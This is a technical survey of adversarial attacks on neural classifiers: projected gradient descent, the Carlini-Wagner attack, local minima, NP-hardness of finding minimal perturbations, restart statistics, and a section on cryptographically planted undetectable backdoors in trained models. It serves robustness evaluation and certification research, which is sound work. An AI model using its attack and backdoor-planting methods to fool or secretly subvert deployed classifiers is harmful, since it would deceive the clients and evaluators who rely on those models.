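# Global optimality in adversarial attacks: what restarts, trust-region methods and exact solvers guarantee

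## The search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within an agreed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The standard illustrations come from image recognition, where pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. One of its figures shows several altered photographs, and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the period, labelled them all "ostrich".

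An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such an input. Random search does poorly. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to 0%.

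So attackers compute the change by solving an optimisation problem, in which they minimise some quantity subject to constraints. For neural networks this problem is non-convex. It can have several local minima, and a method that only moves downhill can stop at one that is not the lowest. If it stops there without finding an adversarial example, the attack has failed, but the model may be robust or the search may have ended at the wrong minimum.

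This ambiguity has caused practical problems because researchers usually test a defence by attacking it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences soon turned out to be wrong. A year earlier, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) had explained such failures in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, arguing that common attacks measure a tractable stand-in for the true worst-case risk and that a model can do well on the stand-in while the true risk stays high.

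### Two formulations

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest one. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class:

g(x) = f_y(x) − max { f_j(x) : j ≠ y }

The model misclassifies x when g(x) is negative. Now let x be the clean input and δ the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to it. There are two natural things to ask for. The first is the worst margin within a fixed perturbation budget ε:

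minimise g(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second is the smallest change that causes an error at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to g(x + δ) < 0

In both, x + δ must also remain a valid input, which for an image usually means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The global solution of the second problem is the minimal perturbation. (Strictly, it sits on the decision boundary, where the margin is exactly zero, with adversarial examples as close to it as one likes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, count a tie as an error, which removes the wrinkle.)

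The double bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of δ, and the answer depends on the choice of norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L∞ budget allows a small change to every pixel. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. L0 is the number of coordinates that change, however large the changes are (it is not a true norm). A common setting for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

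Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, point out where the difficulty sits in each case. The budget problem has a simple convex constraint, a ball, and a non-convex objective. The minimum-norm problem has the simple objective and the non-convex constraint. (They use "margin" for the distance from the input to the decision boundary, which is a different quantity from g.)

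Exact answers to the two problems carry the same information, because the size of the minimal perturbation is the smallest ε at which the lowest margin reaches zero. In practice, minimum-norm attacks are more convenient for measuring a model's accuracy at every budget. They need only a single run, as Pintor, Roli and colleagues note in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, whereas a fixed-budget attack has to start over for each new ε. However, the fixed-budget attack has an easier task, because any negative margin is enough, even if it is not the lowest.

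### Networks made of flat pieces

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is either on (positive input) or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only takes weighted sums and adds constants, so it computes an affine function, whose graph is a straight line for one input variable and a plane for two. The whole network is a continuous function made up of affine pieces, and so is its margin.

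Croce and Hein observe that a linear approximation describes the network exactly inside one piece. Finding the lowest margin over the part of a ball that lies in one piece is a routine convex problem. But the gradient at a point gives no information about the slope beyond the next kink, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The minimum-norm problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that solves every instance quickly.

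A global minimiser is an allowed point with the lowest objective value, and a local minimiser is one whose value is the lowest among nearby allowed points. Attackers would like to find a global minimiser, but when they use gradient methods they are searching for a local one.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack on the budget problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method, both for attacking networks and for generating the adversarial examples on which they trained them. It begins at the clean input or at a random point in the ball. It then computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, takes a step of size α, and projects, which means that it returns to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the allowed region. For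 an L∞ budget the update is

next x = P( x − α · sign(∇g(x)) )

The update uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate because an L∞ step of size α can change every coordinate by α at once, so the only choice is the direction of each change. The projection P clips each coordinate to within ε of its clean value and to the valid pixel range. Mądry and colleagues maximise cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whereas the formula above minimises the margin, so their update has a plus sign. A single step of size ε from the clean input is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which would be exact if the margin were affine over the whole ball.

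According to *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023), the continuous version of PGD stops when the gradient is zero, or when the point lies on the surface of the ball and the gradient is parallel to the surface normal. In the second case, the only improving directions lead out of the ball. Points of both kinds are stationary, meaning that first-order information shows no allowed direction of improvement. Stationary points include local minimisers, but also saddle points, which are not minimisers.

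### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The minimum-norm problem has an awkward constraint, and the usual trick is to move it into the objective as a penalty. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, with the remark that the method would be exact for convex losses and is only an approximation for neural networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the idea into an attack that has served as a yardstick ever since. In the version that accepts any wrong class, which *Torchattacks* (2020) sets out, the L2 attack solves

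minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( g(x + δ), −κ )

When κ = 0, the penalty is zero once the model misclassifies the input, and the objective then depends only on the size of δ. When κ is positive, the penalty reaches zero only if the model misclassifies the input with some confidence. The original paper targets a chosen wrong class and uses the corresponding score difference instead of g.

The attack has to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping them can leave the search at a point where the gradient is zero, so Carlini and Wagner optimise over a new variable w and set x + δ = ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies in range. They minimise with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Each minimisation uses a fixed value of c. If c is too small, the objective is lowest near the clean input, where the classifier makes no error. If c is too large, the first steps move greedily towards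 an error, regardless of distance. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds, repeating the minimisation for each value it tries. In their comparison of objective functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 Adam steps in each.

Carlini and Wagner report that this choice of c gave a perturbation within 5% of optimal in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. "Optimal" here means the best result over all values of c, so the figures don't measure how far these perturbations were from the global minimum. They acknowledge that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so they run it from several random points in a ball whose radius is the size of the best perturbation found so far.

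### A one-dimensional example

Take a model with a single input and the margin

g(x) = 1 + 2x − 14·ReLU(x − 0.1)

The model classifies the clean input, x = 0, correctly with a margin of 1. The margin rises with slope 2 to a peak of 1.2 at x = 0.1, its only kink. There the ReLU switches on, and the margin then falls with slope 2 − 14 = −12. It reaches zero twice, at x = −0.5, since 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and at x = 0.2, since 1 + 0.4 − 14 × 0.1 = 0. The second point is closer to the clean input, so the minimal perturbation is +0.2.

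Descent from 0 never reaches the nearest adversarial example. The slope is positive all the way from 0 to the boundary at −0.5, so descent keeps moving left. A minimum-norm search that follows this path returns a distance of 0.5, two and a half times the true minimum.

With a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.1, PGD started from 0 moves to −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The next step would land on −0.4, and the projection brings it back to −0.3, where it stays. The margin there is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is positive, so an evaluator who trusts the attack records the input as robust. But x = +0.3 is within the same budget and has margin 1 + 0.6 − 14 × 0.2 = −1.2.

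The gradient in this example is correct. The point −0.3 is a true local minimiser, meaning that every allowed point near it has a higher margin. Running PGD for longer, or with smaller steps, does not change the result. Every start to the left of 0.1 leads to −0.3, and these starting points form its basin of attraction.

How much harm this does depends on the budget.

| Budget | PGD from 0 ends at | Margin there | Lowest margin in the budget | Verdict from PGD |
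|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8, at −0.1 | robust, correctly |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −1.2, at +0.3 | robust, wrongly |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −4.8, at +0.6 | not robust, correctly |

In the last row, PGD misses the global minimiser by a wide margin, but its verdict is still correct because the point it finds is adversarial. The false verdicts occur at budgets between 0.2 and 0.5, where an adversarial example exists but descent from 0 cannot reach it.

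Descent still misses the global minimiser under the Carlini–Wagner penalty. With κ = 0 the objective is δ² + c·max(g(δ), 0). Starting from δ = 0, the slope is 2δ + 2c, so the search again moves left. For c below 0.5, descent stops at δ = −c, short of the boundary. For c of 0.5 or more, it stops at −0.5, which the binary search then returns. The global minimiser of this objective is +0.2 for every c above about 0.042. Carlini and Wagner call the penalised problem equivalent to the original in the sense that, for some c, the optimal solutions match. Here both problems have their optimum at +0.2, but descent from δ = 0 does not reach it.

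### What a found example proves and a failed search does not

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the model once on the altered input, however the attacker found it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of text classifiers, calls such a result a "witness". A witness proves that the model is not robust at the attack's perturbation budget. The size of its perturbation is also an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, which is the smallest change that makes an attack succeed.

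A failed search gives no bound in the other direction, because robustness is a claim about every point in the ball and the attack has visited only a few of them. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) call the step from "the attack failed" to "the model is robust" invalid because it treats the failure of a heuristic search as proof of a universal claim. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry* recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure that produced it.

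Certifying robustness requires a lower bound, meaning a proof that the margin stays above zero throughout the ball or, equivalently, that no perturbation below a certain size causes an error. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines verification in these terms. A crude certificate is possible for the one-dimensional model. The margin starts at 1 and its slope is never steeper than 12, so it cannot reach zero within a distance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Descent from 0 gave an upper bound of 0.5, and the true value, 0.2, lies between the two. Better attacks lower the upper bound, better proofs raise the lower bound, and the global minimum is known if they meet.

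The lower bound is harder to get. A complete verifier, or exact solver, would in principle close the gap, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers are faster, but their bounds, though safe, may be too loose to settle the question. Most evaluations therefore rely on attacks, and Croce and Hein found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the minimal perturbation. In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) likewise warn that a suboptimal solution to the budget problem makes the model look more robust than it is.

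The asymmetry carries over from single inputs to whole test sets. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with no adversarial example anywhere in the budget. Attacks can only estimate it, by counting the inputs on which they fail, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, are explicit that the estimate is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may yet turn up. A verifier errs the other way. It counts only the inputs that it can prove robust and, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains, a loose one misses some that are. Hence

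verified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Many papers run several attacks and report the error rate of the strongest, which can make the upper bound on robust accuracy looser than necessary. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues for taking the worst result on each input and then averaging. If ten attacks each fool the model on a different tenth of the test set, each has an error rate of 10%, even though the model has an adversarial example for every input.

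There are three ways to look for solutions that a single descent misses. An attacker can restart the descent from new points and keep the best result. In the example with budget 0.3, a uniformly random start has a one-in-three chance of lying to the right of the kink, from where descent leads to +0.3. A trust-region method takes better steps by minimising a simple model of the objective within a ball around the current point. The ball is kept small enough for the model to be reliable, but the model doesn't account for a kink outside it. An exact solver searches exhaustively, typically by branch and bound. It splits the problem into cases, here the two sides of the kink, and discards a case only after proving that it contains nothing better than the best solution found so far.

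## Proofs about the problem: when the smallest perturbation is hard to find

Gradient descent can miss the nearest adversarial example. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find it for every ReLU network. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

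### From a logic formula to a network

The standard proof comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the exact solver of that name. The proof concerns the problem of deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching for an adversarial example within an L∞ budget is a problem of this form. The input constraints describe a box around the clean input, and the output constraint requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one.

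Katz and colleagues start from 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logic formula makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "A or B or not C". 3-SAT is NP-complete. If networks can encode every such formula, then the question about networks is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

The encoding uses one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of a variable x is 1 − x. A clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the clause values and compares the sum with the number of clauses.

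Because an input can take any value between 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues added a gadget meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the gadget excludes nothing, since an input of ½, for example, passes the test. It also identified a gap in Katz and colleagues' proof that the problem belongs to NP, which used the input itself as the certificate without showing that it has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off pattern of the ReLUs. Fixing this pattern leaves a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies the missing bound on the size of the input.

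The repaired reduction needs only one hidden layer. For a formula with n variables the network computes

h(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ_C ReLU(1 − s_C(x))

where |xᵢ − ½| is the sum of two ReLUs, and s_C(x) adds up the values of the three literals in clause C. The first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. At such a corner of the box, the second sum is zero if every clause is true. So h reaches n/2 if, and only if, some assignment satisfies the formula.

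A small change turns this into a question about adversarial examples. Suppose each clause has three different variables. If no assignment satisfies the formula, h never exceeds n/2 − 1. This is because some clause is false at the corner nearest to x, and its penalty at x is at least 1 minus the total distance of its three variables from that corner. The first sum is below its maximum of n/2 by at least the same distance, so h is at most n/2 − 1. Define the margin as g(x) = (n − 1)/2 − h(x) and put the clean input at the centre of the box, where h is zero and the margin is positive. An L∞ budget of ½ covers the box. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the lowest margin is −½, and otherwise it is at least ½.

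Even the single clause "A or B or C" produces a bad local minimiser. Seven of the eight corners are adversarial, with margin −½, and only (0, 0, 0) is not. Descent that starts with all three inputs equal and slightly below ½ lowers them together until their sum falls below 1. The clause's ReLU then switches on and its slope exactly cancels the slope of the other terms, so the gradient becomes zero at a margin of ½. Another start would have succeeded, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, and perhaps only one of them satisfies it.

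Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard even when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit k, however, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that solves a linear programme for each of the 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs.

Another natural restriction is a small input dimension, which Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) study in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) affine pieces. An algorithm can go through them all in polynomial time if d and ℓ are fixed. Froese and colleagues show that this is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which states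 that 3-SAT needs exponential time. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs, so the exponent is far too large for this method to be practical. If depth can grow, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for a network with a single input.

### Approximation is hard too

Finding a perturbation that is provably close to the smallest is also hard, at least for the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimal L1 perturbation of every ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem describes how this factor grows with n and doesn't give a figure for a particular network.

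Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. The network has one input per set, and all inputs are 0 at the clean point. Raising an input to 1 selects its set. A unit for each element takes the maximum over the sets that contain it, and the output takes the minimum over the elements, so the output becomes positive only when the selected sets cover everything. The L1 size of the perturbation is then the number of selected sets, and an algorithm that approximated one would approximate the other. (Weng and colleagues count each maximum or minimum as one neuron. Building them from ReLUs takes more, which alters the constant in front of the logarithm but not the logarithmic growth.)

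This limits certificates as much as attacks. If an upper bound is guaranteed to be within a factor α of the minimum, dividing it by α gives a lower bound with the same guarantee. Multiplying by α converts such a lower bound back, so neither kind of bound is easier to compute to within a given factor.

The fixed-budget problem is also hard. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) states that maximising the loss over a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

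### Adversarial examples behind a key

The problem can be NP-hard even if only a few unusual networks are difficult. Cryptographic constructions give a stronger result by producing whole families of classifiers in which every input has adversarial examples nearby, but no efficient search is likely to find one.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input so that the classifier gets it wrong.

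Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in polynomial time. The dishonest trainer treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and adds a routine to the classifier that checks the signature and overrides the output if the signature is valid. Someone who reads the weights may notice the routine, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. But even with the weights, no polynomial-time search can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

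The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can inspect everything, including the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws the weights of one hidden layer of cosine units at random and trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer draws the hidden weights from a distribution with a secret direction and otherwise follows the algorithm. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which flips the predicted class. The perturbation has an L2 length of about dᶜ, where d is the input dimension and c can be any small positive constant. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with a length of about √d for naturally occurring adversarial examples. One weakness is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtraction.

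A third construction does much the same for a random ReLU network with one hidden layer.

| Construction | Assumption | What the searcher sees, and cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to any classifier | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to invert) | with queries only, cannot detect the backdoor; even with the weights, cannot trigger it |
| Random Fourier features | finding short vectors in integer lattices is hard in the worst case | with weights and training data, cannot tell the classifier from an honest one |
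| Random ReLU network, one hidden layer | detecting a sparse direction of raised variance in random data is hard | with the weights, cannot tell the network from an honest one |

Suppose that honest training produced a classifier with no adversarial examples within the budget. No attack can succeed on that classifier, so an attack that succeeded on the backdoored copy would distinguish the two. If no polynomial-time test can tell them apart, then every polynomial-time attack on the backdoored copy must almost always fail, however it chooses its steps and with any polynomial number of restarts. An exact solver could still find the adversarial example, given exponential time.

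The argument depends on the honest classifier being robust. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the protection against copying a signature backdoor as "comparative", because ordinary adversarial examples may be easy to find anyway. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that it does not analyse whether an attacker without the key can do as well or better. PGD might immediately find adversarial examples for an ordinary image classifier with such a backdoor. The two constructions that hide the backdoor from someone with the weights leave the hidden layer untrained, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-feature result a proof of concept.

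Computational hardness can also help the defender. Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, had already used digital signatures to build classification tasks where it does. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) reports that their classifiers withstand every polynomial-time attacker, although no classifier for the task withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power. Checking a signature requires only the public key, so reading the checking routine does not help anyone forge one. However, Garg and colleagues obtain their tasks by modifying natural ones, and they leave open whether image classification could have the same protection. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* also describes other settings, which it attributes to Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, where polynomial-time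 attackers are as strong as unlimited ones and hardness does not help the defender.

### Where the best perturbation is easy

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest perturbation directly. Let the margin be g(x) = w·x + b. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ, and among all δ of a given L2 length, the one that points along −w lowers it most. The minimal L2 perturbation therefore has length g(x)/‖w‖₂. Under an L∞ budget ε, the best choice is to move every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the minimal L∞ perturbation has size g(x)/‖w‖₁. With several classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each wrong class and keeps the smallest result.

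The formula carries over to a ReLU network as long as the search stays within one affine piece. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that if the piece around x is large enough, there is an adversarial example at a distance just over |g(x)|/‖∇g(x)‖. This distance is only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. In the one-dimensional model of the previous section, the formula gives 0.5, but the true minimum is 0.2, which lies past the kink.

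Networks with random weights are almost as easy to attack as linear classifiers. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, study random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower with depth. They prove that for most such networks and most inputs x, there is an adversarial example at an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps shrink to zero, finds it, and so does gradient descent with small enough steps. Without the constants and logarithmic factors, this distance would be about 1/55 of ‖x‖ for a CIFAR-10 image.

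*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the input has length √d and the output has size about 1, one gradient step of length about 1 changes the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) extends the analysis to any constant depth and explains why the attack works. These networks are close to linear near a typical input, so the initial gradient remains accurate enough over the whole distance that the attack has to cover.

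*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) traces how later work removed the conditions on layer width and then covered convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images. It describes a distance of order ‖x‖/√d as essentially the smallest possible. The search in these networks therefore finds a perturbation whose size is within constant or logarithmic factors of the minimum, though not necessarily the minimum itself.

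### The guarantee for a single gradient run

For networks that are neither linear nor random, the general guarantee is much weaker. The textbook theorem assumes a smooth objective f, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Take projected gradient descent with step size 1/L on the ball of allowed inputs, and let G be L times the displacement that a step produces after projection. Away from the surface of the ball, G has the same length as the gradient. Each step lowers f by at least ‖G‖²/(2L), and the total decrease cannot exceed the gap between the starting value f(x₀) and the lowest value f* in the ball. After T steps, therefore, the smallest ‖G‖ so far satisfies

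‖G‖² ≤ 2L·( f(x₀) − f* ) / T

Running the attack for longer drives G towards zero, so the run approaches stationarity. The bound contains f*, but it does not guarantee that the run gets near that value. In the one-dimensional model with a budget of 0.3, G is zero at −0.3, which is the wrong answer.

Standard attacks on ReLU networks do not satisfy even these assumptions. The gradient jumps at a kink, so no finite L exists. For example, the slope of |t| has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, and a method with a fixed step size jumps back and forth across that minimum without reaching a small gradient. Convergence theorems for such functions require steps that shrink towards zero and a weaker definition of a stationary point.

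The sign steps that PGD takes under an L∞ budget can oscillate on smooth functions too, because their length does not shrink with the gradient. For f(t) = t²/2 and step size α, a sign step from t = 0.3α leads to −0.7α, where f is more than five times as high, and the next step leads back. In d dimensions, with no constraint active, the smoothness assumption guarantees a decrease in f only while ‖∇f‖₁ is greater than αLd/2. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation, and an attack that keeps the best point it has visited loses little from it, but neither remedy helps with a bad basin of attraction.

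### Worst-case hardness and trained networks

A hardness theorem describes the worst case in a family of problems. Sälzer and Lange remark that real networks easily meet the conditions under which their problem is hard. Trained networks therefore belong to a family that contains hard cases, but this doesn't show that the problem is hard for any particular trained network.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences that a little noise would destroy, such as the cancelling slopes in the one-clause example. He takes a network whose weights and biases lie between −1 and 1, and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to each of them. If an exact solver had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, randomised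 algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few researchers believe is possible.

The proof relies on formulas in which either all the clauses can be true together or at most nine-tenths of them can. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. With m clauses, the gap between the two maximum outputs grows in proportion to m. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it stays smaller than the gap, and the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). This is a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring and auditing the proof, so independent checking would be welcome. The theorem lets an adversary choose the network before the noise is added, and he says it does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

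There is less theory about trained networks, but it suggests that some are easy to attack. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies settings in which gradient flow converges to a two-layer ReLU network that small L2 perturbations can fool on every training example, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

Finding an adversarial example can be easier than proving that none exists. Where adversarial examples are plentiful, a weak attack can find one quickly. But because the existence question is NP-complete, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. The theorems therefore matter most for defended models and for budgets just below the minimal perturbation, where a failed attack is also hardest to interpret. A client who did not oversee the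 training has another reason for caution, because every efficient attack would also fail on an otherwise robust model with a well-hidden backdoor.

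## Probability theory of restarts

An attacker who restarts descent from random points needs only one of them to lie in the right basin of attraction. Suppose one random start leads to an adversarial example with probability p. Then N independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs (1 − p)^N to equal 0.05, which takes N = ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)) starts. Since ln 20 is about 3, and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small, about 3/p starts are enough.

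In the one-dimensional model with a budget of 0.3, a uniformly random start lies to the right of the kink at 0.1 with probability p = 1/3. The probability that at least one of eight such starts succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%.

p depends on the attack as well as on the model. If each run takes only five steps of 0.01, it reaches the boundary at 0.2 only from starts beyond 0.15, and p drops to 1/4. Short runs may also weaken standard tools. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two attacks from the AutoAttack package past their default iteration limits. They found that the defaults mostly stop the search too early, and that the number of steps needed varies from image to image.

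### From one coordinate to ten

Restarts become expensive when several things have to go right at once. Take an input with d coordinates, each between −0.3 and 0.3, and the margin

G(x) = (1/d) · Σ g(xᵢ) + 1.2 − 0.8/d

where g is the margin of the one-dimensional model. The sign of the gradient in each coordinate depends only on that coordinate, so PGD carries out d copies of the one-dimensional search side by side. Each coordinate ends either at −0.3, where g is 0.4, or at +0.3, where g is −1.2. If k coordinates end on the wrong side, the final margin is (1.6k − 0.8)/d, which is negative only for k = 0. All d coordinates must therefore start to the right of the kink, and p = 3⁻ᵈ.

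| Coordinates d | p | Starts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 26 |
| 5 | 1/243 | 727 |
| 10 | 1/59,049 | about 177,000 |
| 20 | 1/3,486,784,401 | about 10 billion |

With ten coordinates, all 1,024 corners of the box are local minimisers. Only one corner is adversarial, and it has the smallest basin of attraction. The corner with the highest margin has the largest basin, with 1.7% of the volume. Descent still helps a great deal, because a random point in the box is adversarial with probability only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

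This margin is artificial, a sum with one term per coordinate. An attacker who knew this could try both ends of each coordinate in turn and find the global optimum in about twenty evaluations. Real networks may or may not be much easier for PGD to attack, and the restart formula cannot be used to determine which.

### A guarantee in the limit

If each independent restart has a positive probability p of finding the global optimum, the chance that at least one of N restarts finds it approaches 1 as N grows. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, state that finding the global optimum requires either that its basin have positive volume or that the set of possible inputs be finite. The guarantee is asymptotic, so without a lower bound on p, the attacker cannot use it to decide how many restarts are enough.

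Li and colleagues also try to account for the restarts that fail. Their framework trains a classifier, such as a spam filter, attacks the malicious training examples, adds the altered versions to the training data and repeats until the attack produces nothing new. If the attack always finds the best evasion, the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk that any retraining could achieve. Their attack improves one randomly chosen feature at a time and can get stuck, so they run it from L random points and let p_L be the probability that the best result is still suboptimal. With B malicious examples, they add a correction to the bound, which at 95% confidence is

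δ = B·p_L + ½ · ( a + √(a² + 8a·B·p_L) ), with a = ln 20

For 1,000 malicious examples and p_L = 1%, this allows about 19 additional mistakes, including the 10 expected suboptimal attacks.

Li and colleagues report that p_L falls towards zero quickly for several learning algorithms. However, if one start reaches the global optimum with probability q, then p_L = (1 − q)^L, so the correction depends on q, which the attacker doesn't know either. Measuring q requires knowing the true optimum. The best result of a very long run can replace it, but such a run would miss an optimum with a tiny basin.

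### What N failures show

If all N restarts fail, the 95% upper bound on p, the probability that a single restart succeeds, is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N. For any larger p, N failures in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. Medical statisticians call the 3/N approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 20 failed restarts, p could still be as high as 14%, and after 100, as high as 3%.

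The bound limits p, the chance that another start of the same kind will succeed, but it does not rule out an adversarial example. In the ten-coordinate model, p is 0.0017%, so 100 random starts all fail with probability 99.8%. An evaluator who sees them all fail correctly concludes that p is at most 3%, but the model is not robust.

A Bayesian analysis makes the missing assumption explicit as a prior on p. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the bound hardly changes, becoming 3/(N + 1), if every value of p is equally likely beforehand. But other priors are also meant to express ignorance, and after 20 trials without an event, the 95% bounds from such priors range from nearly zero to 13.3%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using real prior knowledge and reporting the whole posterior distribution.

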